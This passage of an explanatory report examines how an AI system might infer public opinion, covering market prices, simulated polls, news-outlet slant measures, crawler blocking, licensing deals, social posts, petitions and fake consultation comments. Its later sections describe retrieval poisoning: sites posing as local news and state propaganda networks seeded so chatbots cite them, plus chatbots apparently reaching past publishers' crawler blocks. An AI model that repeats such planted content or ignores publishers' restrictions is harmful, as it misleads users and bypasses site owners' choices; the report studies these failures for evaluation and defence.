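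Market prices also reflect the views of an unrepresentative group. In CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), Nathaniel Rakich, who used to edit election coverage at FiveThirtyEight, describes a market price as the conventional wisdom of people who bet on elections. A reader can examine a pollster's methods, funding and record, but can't audit why a market arrived at its price. The gambling expert Dustin Gouker defends markets as a source of real-time information to supplement forecasts. They may be useful for that, since bettors are predicting what will happen. A market on whether the assisted dying bill will pass would measure bettors' expectations of Parliament, which could reject a popular bill or pass an unpopular one. Bettors also read polls, so a system that averaged a price with the polls would count some evidence twice.

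The other substitute is a simulated poll. A researcher has a language model answer as hundreds or thousands of invented people, each with a set age, sex, education and so on, and adds up the answers. Dimock counts these synthetic surveys among the things that made the 2026 midterms hard to follow.

Simulations can closely match real results that the model has already learned. Bradshaw and colleagues' state predictions, for example, were close for 2020 but not for 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that simulated people can be far too alike even when their averages match those of real people. Simulations improve when they draw on recent interviews with similar people, as ValuesRAG does with past survey answers, but the evidence then comes from those interviews. Without new data, a model can't reflect a sharp swing to the left among young Americans since its training ended.

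The sample size of a simulated poll also doesn't measure its precision. Ten thousand simulated respondents all share the errors of one model, so adding more reduces only the random variation in its output. The model's error corresponds to $s$ in the formula for polls, and averaging doesn't reduce it. A pollster might sensibly use a simulation to test a draft questionnaire, but an opinion feed should reject any "poll" that doesn't list the dates on which someone interviewed real people.

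## Choosing news outlets

Ipsos found that two in three Britons support legalising assisted dying in principle, but that figure doesn't show why people who accept the principle might still oppose a particular bill. An AI system can learn more about their reasons from the news. Reporters cover events, such as an MP reintroducing the bill, and arguments, such as whether a dying patient might feel pressured to choose death. They also identify the doctors, charities, churches and campaign groups on each side, and they can raise a consideration, such as hospice funding, before any pollster asks about it.

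News can't show how many people hold a view. Reporters pick interviewees because they are affected, well informed or willing to talk, so interviewees aren't a random sample. An article that quotes one supporter and one opponent shows that people disagree, but it would look the same whether public support was 50% or 90%. Counting articles doesn't help, because one speech may lead to fifty of them. This suggests that a system that adjusted its conduct to the balance of coverage would be following editors' decisions rather than public opinion.

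An operator should choose outlets that together cover the main arguments and the people making them, and use polls to measure how many people hold each view. The main difficulty is slant, a consistent tilt in what an outlet covers or how it words its coverage, relative to a stated reference point.

### Topic choice, wording and quotation

A definition of media bias needs a reference point because nobody knows what unslanted coverage would look like. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Media Bias Detector* that bias in statistics means a departure from a true value, and that news coverage generally has no agreed true value. People who call an article biased are usually comparing it with their own opinions. Researchers can only compare outlets with one another, or an outlet with its own past coverage.

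Wang and colleagues separate selection, meaning which events, people and issues an outlet emphasises, from framing, meaning how it presents them. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) adds the amount of space that an outlet gives each side. For an opinion feed, it is useful to look for slant in three places:

- **Topic choice.** A newspaper might run a story every week about patients who travel abroad to die and never report on disabled people who fear a change in the law.
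- **Wording.** One outlet writes "assisted dying" and another "assisted suicide". Wang and colleagues give the example of a protest that one article describes as a riot and another as a peaceful demonstration.
- **Quotation.** An article can use neutral language throughout and still quote four opponents of the bill and one supporter.

An AI system that summarises articles in its own neutral words removes some of the slant in wording. It can't correct slant in story selection or quotation, because it can't restore a story the outlet never ran or an argument from someone the reporter never called. Slant in quotation is probably the hardest to notice, since every sentence in the article may be accurate.

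An outlet's slant can also vary by subject. Wang and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to label individual articles by topic, tone and political lean. In their example, *The Wall Street Journal* looks roughly neutral overall but leans Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. An operator who included it as a "centre" source would give users right-leaning coverage of immigration.

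### Measuring slant by audience

The easiest way to score an outlet's partisan lean is to look at who reads or shares it. *DomainDemo* (2025), a dataset of the websites that different groups of Americans shared on Twitter, compares each site's sharers with a baseline drawn from all the sites in the data. A negative score means Democrats share the site more than the baseline and Republicans share it less. CNN's site scores −0.132, and news9.com, a local news site in Oklahoma City, scores +0.297.

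Scores are relative to the average pattern of sharing on Twitter, so an outlet that scores zero has typical sharers for that platform, who may differ from the country as a whole.

The main objection is that the score measures an outlet's audience rather than its articles. Oklahoma is heavily Republican, so most people who share a local station's articles there would probably be Republicans, even if the station covered little but storms and high-school football. People also share articles to attack them. And an outlet could score near zero because all its articles are moderate, or because some please the left and others please the right.

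### Measuring slant by text

A second method compares news outlets' language with politicians' language. *The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) describes this as one of the main approaches to estimating media bias. The best-known example is *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which scored 433 American daily newspapers that together had about three-quarters of the country's daily circulation.

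Gentzkow and Shapiro began with everything members of Congress said on the record in 2005. They looked for two- and three-word phrases that one party used much more than the other, dropped those that newspapers hardly ever print or print constantly, and kept the 1,000 most partisan. For example, "death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, but Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Politicians often choose such phrases deliberately. A Republican consultant's 2005 memo told candidates discussing Social Security to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts", because two-thirds of Americans wanted to "personalize" the program and only a third would "privatize" it.

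The next step turns phrases into a score. Let $y$ be a legislator's ideology, which Gentzkow and Shapiro measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the legislator's constituency. For each phrase $p$, they fitted a straight line, $a_p + b_p y$, that predicts how large a part of a legislator's partisan vocabulary the phrase makes up. For a newspaper $n$ that uses the phrase with relative frequency $f_{pn}$, they then found the value of $y$ that best fits all 1,000 phrases at once:

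$$\hat{y}_n = \frac{\sum_p b_p\,(f_{pn} - a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}.$$

Suppose there were only two phrases, and each legislator said "death tax" at a rate equal to Bush's vote share in the place they represented, and "estate tax" the rest of the time. Where Bush won 30% of the vote, for example, the legislator would say "death tax" 30% of the time and "estate tax" 70% of the time. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ for "death tax", and $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ for "estate tax". A newspaper that printed "death tax" 40% of the time would score $(0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4$, which means its phrasing would match that of a legislator from a place where Bush won 40%.

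Gentzkow and Shapiro's index uses Congress in 2005 as its reference point. They state that it compares newspapers with one another, not with "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

The scores are also noisy. When the researchers applied the formula to the legislators themselves, the estimates correlated at 0.61 with the actual vote shares, so only 37% of the variation ($0.61^2$) reflected ideology. If newspapers' scores are equally noisy, 63% of the variation between them is noise. Among newspapers with enough data, the scores correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings on a media directory. An operator could reasonably use such scores to tell a clearly left-leaning newspaper from a clearly right-leaning one, but not to rank two newspapers with similar scores.

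The more serious objection is that a phrase can identify a party in Congress and mean something else in a newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the *Chicago Defender*, which was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of its score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicted liberal views in Congress, but which the *Defender*, a black newspaper, used to name the community it serves.

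The 2005 phrases would be of little use for British coverage of assisted dying. MPs vote on the subject by conscience rather than by party, so even an up-to-date list of Labour and Conservative phrases might miss the division. It would probably be better to compare outlets' language with the speeches of MPs who voted for the bill and those who voted against it. The resulting score would apply only to this issue, which is enough for a system answering a question about assisted dying.

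Phrase counts also miss slant in an outlet's quotations. An earlier method by Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo, which Gentzkow and Shapiro describe, came closer to measuring it. The method placed think tanks on a political scale based on which members of Congress cited them, then scored 20 news outlets based on which think tanks the outlets mentioned.

Language models can now label whole articles, as in Wang and colleagues' tool, which makes it practical to score an outlet separately on each subject. But a model may have political leanings of its own, and its labels are hard to check because people disagree so much about how to label the news. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2025), agreement among people classifying the framing of headlines was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 gave the same label to a repeated headline 94% of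 the time, which shows that it is consistent but not that its labels are correct.

### Ratings by experts

The third method is to use professional ratings of news outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site, places outlets on a seven-point political scale and rates their factual reporting separately. NewsGuard, a commercial firm, scores reliability out of 100. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers commonly treat sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

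Ratings of news outlets depend on the raters' criteria and, for political ratings, on where the raters place the centre. A centre chosen for American politics may be wrong for Britain. Ratings also usually apply to a whole outlet, so they don't show how its coverage varies by subject.

The main objection to reliability ratings is that they depend on the raters' judgment. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) found that different sets of ratings largely agree, so the choice of rater probably matters less than this objection suggests. But the raters could all make the same mistake and still agree, just as pollsters can share an error that averaging their polls won't reveal.

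The most prominent dispute is about NewsGuard. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in late 2024 that the firm had led advertising boycotts against conservative outlets and seemed to give major left-leaning ones "a free pass". NewsGuard (2026) called this incorrect in a petition to the commission and noted that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC.

Neither side's argument settles whether the ratings are fair. One pair of outlets is weak evidence about thousands of ratings. A lower average for conservative outlets wouldn't prove bias either, because the average would also be lower if those outlets made more errors. A fairer test would have people with different political views apply the nine criteria to articles without knowing who published them.

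The dispute has continued in court. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the FTC was investigating whether the online advertising industry had conspired to deprive "disfavored" outlets of revenue. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard sued in February 2026 and that the FTC dropped its demand for records in April. By then the FTC had a settlement that bars three advertising groups from steering clients' money based on views about outlets' accuracy or standards, unless the client explicitly asks. A judge declined to block the FTC's orders for now, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered.

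An operator that relies on one rating firm is exposed to pressure on that firm, which might soften its scores or lose the income that pays for them. It would be sensible to record which ratings the system used and when, and to check whether another rater's scores would produce a noticeably different feed.

### Rules for choosing a mix

Suppose an operator uses three outlets with slant scores of −0.4, 0 and +0.4. The feed's average slant is the sum of each outlet's score multiplied by its share of the articles. The shares below are invented.

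| How the system sets the shares | Outlet at −0.4 | Outlet at 0 | Outlet at +0.4 | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the search returns | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.20 |
| Share of the national audience | 45% | 30% | 25% | −0.08 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Equal shares can bring a feed's average slant to zero without making it reflect the public's view on any issue. All three outlets might oppose a policy that two-thirds of the public supports, and the feed would then contain only opposition. What counts as zero also depends on the scale's reference point. If typical sharers on Twitter are to the left of the public, a feed that averages zero on a scale based on them is too. And an outlet that scores zero overall can lean strongly on the subject of the question, as *The Wall Street Journal* example shows.

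The average also doesn't show how varied the feed is. A system that used only the middle outlet would average zero too, but it could miss arguments that appear mainly in the other two. The more varied mix is better for learning what people disagree about.

Choosing equal numbers of outlets from left and right is simple to explain and stops one side from dominating. But someone has to decide where left and right begin, and a website with a few thousand readers can get the same share as a national broadcaster. The rule also assumes that the issue divides left from right. On assisted dying, religion can matter more than party, as Gallup's 2005 experiment suggested, and a feed balanced by party could leave out religious outlets altogether.

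**Audience share.** Weighting outlets by readership reflects what people encounter. Readers' politics are related to the newspapers they buy, but far too weakly to infer their opinions from their choice of newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro found some support for the theory that people choose newspapers they agree with. Right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in Republican postal districts, and the politics of potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant. Owners explained about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If 63% of the variation is noise, readers' politics would account for roughly half of the rest. People also choose newspapers for the sport or the crossword, and many people read none.

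**A reliability threshold.** Admitting only outlets above a certain rating keeps out most fabricated stories, including many from sites that pose as local newspapers. It can also conflict with balance. Imagine ten outlets at −0.4 and ten at +0.4, of which eight on the left and five on the right pass the threshold. The average slant of those that pass is

$$\frac{8 \times (-0.4) + 5 \times 0.4}{13} = -0.09.$$

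The operator can restore an average of zero by lowering the threshold for right-leaning outlets, which lets in less accurate reporting, or by counting each of the five right-leaning outlets 1.6 times, which makes the feed depend more on their individual choices. A high rating for each source doesn't guarantee a balanced set. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which nearly 99% of the sources chatbots cited were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left. The researchers left open whether the models, their search tools or the supply of news caused the tilt.

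The operator can resolve part of the conflict by separating facts from arguments. An outlet that often gets facts wrong is a poor source for what a bill contains, but it may be good evidence of what its contributors argue. A system could keep a strict threshold for factual claims and cite outlets that fail it only to show that somebody is making an argument, labelling those citations accordingly.

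**Breadth of region and language.** A feed can be narrow in region and language as well as in politics. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news from six regional BBC services. Accuracy was 79% for questions in Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. When asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, they used the figure of 10–12% from English-language sources instead of the 7% in the BBC's Hindi article.

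Part of the gap arose because the Hindi service ran more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. English sources didn't always hurt accuracy. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received more than twice as many citations as the leading Russian outlet, yet accuracy was within about two points of that for questions in English. But these questions were factual, and a foreign outlet can report facts correctly. It seems fairly safe to infer that foreign outlets are a worse substitute when the question is what Russians or Hindi speakers are arguing about, because they select and explain stories for readers elsewhere.

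Requiring outlets in the target population's languages and regions would correct some of this. Such a rule is harder to apply because fewer of those outlets are likely to have slant or reliability scores, so the operator would need people who know the local press.

No single rule is enough for choosing outlets. For a question about values, an operator could start with a modest reliability threshold, make sure the outlets cover the target population's regions and languages, and then check whether the articles include the main positions on the issue. This last check is more useful than balancing left-right scores. For assisted dying, the operator would look for supporters, opponents on principle, and people who would accept a law only with better palliative care.

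### How blocking changes the mix

The system often can't retrieve an outlet the operator chooses, although all these rules assume it can. Most news sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that may visit and the pages they may read. Crawlers don't have to follow it, but those of the major AI companies generally do.

Reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to disallow AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, studied 4,079 websites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated as either reputable news or misinformation. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

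The 60% figure overstates how much is missing from retrieval, because some of the crawlers collect training data and others fetch pages for users. OpenAI, for example, has used GPTBot for training data and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. Misinformation sites made up 13% of the sampled sites with a valid file, but they would make up about 20% to 24% of those still open to ChatGPT-User. That calculation counts sites, not articles, and a search engine may rank most of the misinformation too low to matter. The study also left out strongly partisan outlets that fall between its two categories, so it doesn't show how blocking affects the balance of left and right.

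An outlet that blocks the crawler can easily upset that balance. If the operator gives the three outlets in the table equal shares and the one at +0.4 blocks the crawler, the remaining two have an average slant of −0.20. This is the same average as for the unmanaged search, although the operator's rule hasn't changed.

When a news outlet blocks an AI system, the system may still find the same facts elsewhere. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, every question came from a BBC article. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, but they answered 90% and 85% of the questions correctly, respectively, by using other sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of answers, which the researchers think may be because it follows publishers' restrictions less strictly. Losing an outlet probably matters more for questions about values, because another outlet may report the same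 vote in Parliament but quote different people about it.

The search provider also affects the mix of outlets before an operator's rule applies. Poudel and Weninger searched for 57 contested topics on three news search engines in autumn 2024. Google favoured NPR, CNN and *The Guardian*, while Bing strongly favoured MSN, another Microsoft service. Adding "Trump" to a query brought in more left-leaning outlets, perhaps because outlets write a lot about politicians they oppose. An operator therefore needs to check the mix for each kind of question users ask, since an average over all questions could hide a tilt on some of them.

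### Licences and the IPPR study

Publishers that restrict access to their articles can also sell that access. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI has agreements with publishers including the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, News Corp and the German company Axel Springer. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) puts the News Corp deal, which covers *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, at more than $250 million over five years.

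The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined how such arrangements might affect the news that people see. For *Revealed* (2026), published on 30 January, IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, adds that IPPR ran the test in October and November 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the queries, and counted only citations within the text of an answer.

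| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | Answers citing *The Guardian* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 58% |
| Google Gemini | 0% | 53% |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | Not given |
| Perplexity | 36% | Not given |

ChatGPT cited *The Telegraph* in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Because all four are to the right of *The Guardian*, few editors would say ChatGPT gave a balanced mix of sources on British politics at the time.

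IPPR calls the study a small-scale experiment. With 100 queries, the margin of error on the 58% is about ten percentage points, and finding no BBC citations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Both calculations assume that the queries are a random sample of what people ask, which they aren't, because a language model wrote them. The main differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they describe only those tools in those two months. IPPR noted that the sources "can change overnight".

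City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources" and respects the choice of publishers such as the BBC that don't want it to use their content. OpenAI also said it was the only major AI company to have partnerships with leading UK publishers.

The reply accounts well for the BBC's absence, and the evidence from Google's two products supports it. Tobitt explains that publishers could opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but opting out of AI Overviews would make them less visible there. The BBC was missing from Gemini but was the top source in AI Overviews. Google runs both products, so a general preference for or against the BBC can't explain the difference. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the broadcaster's block. The company says it respects robots.txt but also works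 with outside crawlers.

OpenAI's reply doesn't explain why *The Guardian* appeared so often. *The Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which may be why it came top. The licence could give the system access to the outlet, lead the system to favour it over other outlets it can also access, or both.

Reasonable evidence supports the first effect. In a journalist's informal 2023 test of 24 news brands, described in Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, ChatGPT could not retrieve headlines from *The Guardian*, which was then blocking GPTBot. Two years later, with a licence in place, *The Guardian* was ChatGPT's most-cited news source. The comparison is only suggestive, because the test was informal and ChatGPT sometimes listed headlines from sites that blocked it.

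The evidence that OpenAI favours licensed outlets is much weaker. *The Guardian* was also the top source on Gemini, where it received 37% of links to publishers, compared with 27% on ChatGPT. A deal with OpenAI can't explain its position on a Google product. Poudel and Weninger had found that Google News favoured *The Guardian* in 2024, so the newspaper may do well in search, perhaps because its articles are free to read. News Corp owns *The Sun* and has one of the largest known licensing deals, yet *The Sun* appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers.

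To test whether a licence changes an outlet's ranking, researchers would need to run the same queries every week before and after a deal takes effect, and compare the outlet with similar ones that have no deal but are equally open to the crawler. If only the licensed outlet's citations rose, the licence would be the likely cause.

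## Judging posts, petitions, official statements and planted articles

Much of what an AI system can retrieve about assisted dying comes from people whom no editor or pollster chose. MPs make statements, campaigners collect signatures, members of the public post, and organisations publish pages that look like news. Most of this is evidence that somebody holds a view. But these people chose to speak, as members of an opt-in panel choose to join, and nobody weights them to match the population.

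### Who posts

People are more likely to speak publicly if they feel strongly, have time, or belong to a group that asks them to. These traits can be much more common on one side of an issue than the other.

Posting is also very uneven. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) matched survey respondents to their public accounts and found that 10% of users wrote 97% of American adults' tweets about national politics over a year. About 22% of American adults used Twitter at the time, so nearly all of these tweets came from roughly 2% of adults.

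The formula for nonresponse bias also works for posts if $p_i$ becomes the number of posts that person $i$ writes. Suppose 65% of 1,000 people support a policy, but only 40 of the 100 most active people do, and those 100 write 97% of the posts. If supporters and opponents within each group post equally often, the share of posts that support the policy is

$$0.97 \times \frac{40}{100} + 0.03 \times \frac{610}{900} \approx 41\%.$$

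A system that read these posts would conclude that a popular policy was unpopular, and reading more of them wouldn't correct the error. Counting each account once would reduce the problem, but most people never post about politics and one person can run many accounts. In the extreme case, a system can consult a single person's posts, as Grok has done with its owner's posts.

People who believe they are outnumbered may say less, which makes their view look even rarer. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to address climate change, but people believed that only 43% were. Someone who tells a reporter that nobody in their area wants a carbon tax may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

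Language models can reproduce such misperceptions. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict what people in each country believed about others' willingness to pay, and the most accurate, Anthropic's Claude, was off by about five points on average. Claude was reproducing the misperceptions as asked, but a system that didn't distinguish what people think from what they think others think could plausibly report the second as the first.

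### Politicians' accounts of what voters want

Politicians can misjudge what voters think, even though they have a professional reason to know and an AI system might therefore treat their statements as expert evidence. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014, asking how much their constituents supported policies on nine issues. They compared the answers with estimates based on large public surveys. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than the estimates indicated, and Republicans accounted for much of the error.

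Surveys that missed conservatives could explain at most part of this gap, because Republican and Democratic politicians in the same district also gave different estimates for the same constituents. Broockman and Skovron suspect the cause is which citizens contact legislators. In those years Republican citizens were especially likely to do so, particularly when the legislator was a Republican.

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, and most of them also overestimated how conservative voters are. But in *The People Think What I Think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) found that unelected American elites, including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, were about as inaccurate but leaned towards their own views. Because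 the error depends on who is speaking, a system can't correct a claim about public opinion just by moving it a few points to the left.

An official statement is the best evidence of an official position. If a minister says the public wants the assisted dying bill, the system can report that the minister supports it, or at least says so, and look for a poll to check whether the public wants it.

Official statements are least informative about the public where the law punishes disagreement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, explains why its developers filtered Russian-language text on some topics more strictly than other text. Russia suppresses content that contradicts the state's account, so agreement among published sources there doesn't show agreement among Russians. Polls are also a weaker check in such a country, because respondents may be afraid to answer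 honestly.

### Petitions and consultations

A petition counts supporters but gives opponents no way to register disagreement. In 2024, MPs debated a petition calling for a parliamentary vote on assisted dying, which had more than 200,000 signatures. That is about 0.4% of British adults, and the other 99.6% include supporters, opponents and people who never heard of the petition. The signatures establish a minimum for support and show that a campaign could mobilise people, but the petition could have collected as many whether 30% or 80% of the public agreed with it.

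In a public consultation, a government or regulator asks anyone interested to comment on a proposal. Responses can reveal facts and objections that officials missed, such as a hospice's account of how a clause would work on its wards. Because both supporters and opponents can respond, the totals look more like poll results than a petition's signature count does, but they still depend on who heard about the consultation and who organised a response.

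A US consultation in 2017 shows how badly comment totals can mislead. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging to favour them. It received more than 22 million comments. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million were fake.

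A campaign funded by the broadband industry generated about 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. The campaign had hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters, but the firms mostly invented people's consent. Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal, and a single 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of those with automated software.

Several measures of opinion on the repeal are available:

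| Evidence | Share opposed to repeal |
|---|---|
| Fake comments identified by the attorney general | 52% |
| Comments in people's own words | 99.7% |
| Poll of registered voters | 83% |

The first figure is $9.3/(9.3 + 8.5)$, which would suggest an evenly divided country. The second comes from the data scientist Jeff Kao, who in 2017 used software to set aside duplicated and templated comments, then read a random 1,000 of the roughly 800,000 that remained. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran the poll in December 2017, giving respondents a short briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their views.

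Removing the fakes corrects the impression of an even split, but the remaining comments overstate opposition. If the poll was right, there were about five opponents of repeal for every supporter ($83/17$), compared with about 330 among Kao's comments ($99.7/0.3$). On these figures, opponents were nearly 70 times as likely as supporters to write in their own words. The exact ratio is uncertain because only three comments in Kao's sample favoured repeal, but it is certainly large.

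An AI system can learn from those 800,000 comments why people opposed repeal, but it should ignore the count. Fake comments would also be harder to catch now, because Kao's method relied on repeated wording, and the language models that can answer surveys as invented people could word each fake comment differently.

### Sites that pose as local news

Someone who wants to influence an AI system's answers can also publish articles for it to retrieve. American political groups have long run websites that resemble local newspapers, often called "pink slime". According to the Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news*, both progressive and conservative funders support such sites, though most of them, more than 1,100, belong to one network, Metric Media. Most of the sites carry no locally reported stories. The sites have spread as real local papers have closed.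 AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) notes that American newspapers employed just over a third as many journalists in 2024 as in 2005.

In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how often chatbots cite these sites, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results. The analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers, 24 from each chatbot. At least one partisan site appeared in 48.2% of the answers, with rates ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of the answers, the text named no source except a partisan site.

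Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. A voter in Alaska, for instance, might see citations to *The Alaska Independent* and *The Alaska Navigator* without learning that American Independent Media runs the first and the Republican-aligned group One Nation runs the second.

The 48.2% probably overstates how often voters come across such sites, because the prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had picked in advance. With only 24 answers each, the chatbots' scores have margins of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is meaningful but most of the ranking isn't. Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, 80 didn't mention its politics. This finding is stronger because it doesn't depend on how typical the questions were.

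Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots favoured the left. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes in detail a related test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported on 30 October. NPR put 37 questions about competitive House races and other contests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. ChatGPT cited a network promoting mostly Democratic candidates in 19 answers. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo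 Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

The *Beacon* belonged to a group of 37 sites. Registration records show that all of them were set up on 15 September, 36 of them within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who registered them. McCann didn't respond to its questions, and another candidate the network promoted denied being behind it.

Gemini cited none of these sites, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites were also missing from Google's first page of results. One had ranked highly in early October, after which Google found a policy violation and acted on it. So a search provider could keep the network out while its pages stayed online. NPR ran each question only once in the main test. After OpenAI replied to the findings, NPR repeated one question five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time.

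The people behind these sites were trying to win votes, and neither test included questions about what the public thinks. Still, it is fairly safe to infer that the same method would work for public opinion. A site called something like the *Kalamazoo Beacon* could publish 16 articles about residents' anger over a planned data centre, and a system with no local poll might report the anger as widespread.

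### State-aligned sources

Governments also publish news. Siskind (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025, ending each with an instruction to cite sources. The study, *AI-Amplified Narratives*, was written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. State-aligned outlets, which Siskind describes as propaganda aligned with the interests of US adversaries, appeared in 57% of responses.

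That description depends on debatable categories. FDD's own regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They excluded the BBC, which has public funding but editorial freedom, and included Al Jazeera, which Qatar mostly funds, and Turkey's Anadolu Agency. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source in the study. Qatar hosts a major American air base and Turkey is a member of NATO, so describing their media as adversary propaganda is at least contentious. Al Jazeera may well be slanted on Gaza, but it isn't the same kind of source as the Pravda network, a set of sites that republish Russian state material as if it were independent news.

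A response also counted if it cited one such outlet among several independent ones, whatever it used the outlet for, but *China Daily* is a sensible source for a question about China's position on Taiwan. A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) looked only for Russian state and pro-Kremlin sources in answers to questions in five languages. The Odessa Journal reports an overall rate of about 18%, with just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones.

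FDD's explanation for its result is more persuasive than its label for it. Siskind points out that many independent newspapers charge readers or block AI systems, while state outlets are usually free and open. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that among state media pages in English-language web crawls, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of that rise could come from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers, and part from controlled outlets publishing more.

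NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026, measured whether the answers were wrong, which counting citations doesn't show. With NewsGuard's help, the researchers took 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

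The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though the search engines had an easier test. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context.

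NPR also found that AI answers and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. The FDD study makes this comparison only in an occasional example, so its 57% figure can't show that chatbots made matters worse. Bad sources may still have done some harm. When Claude failed to debunk a story, it was more likely to cite state-aligned outlets than when it succeeded. The sources could have caused these failures, or the hardest questions could have had few better sources to cite.

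### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage

Researchers disagree about why planted pages reach chatbots' answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

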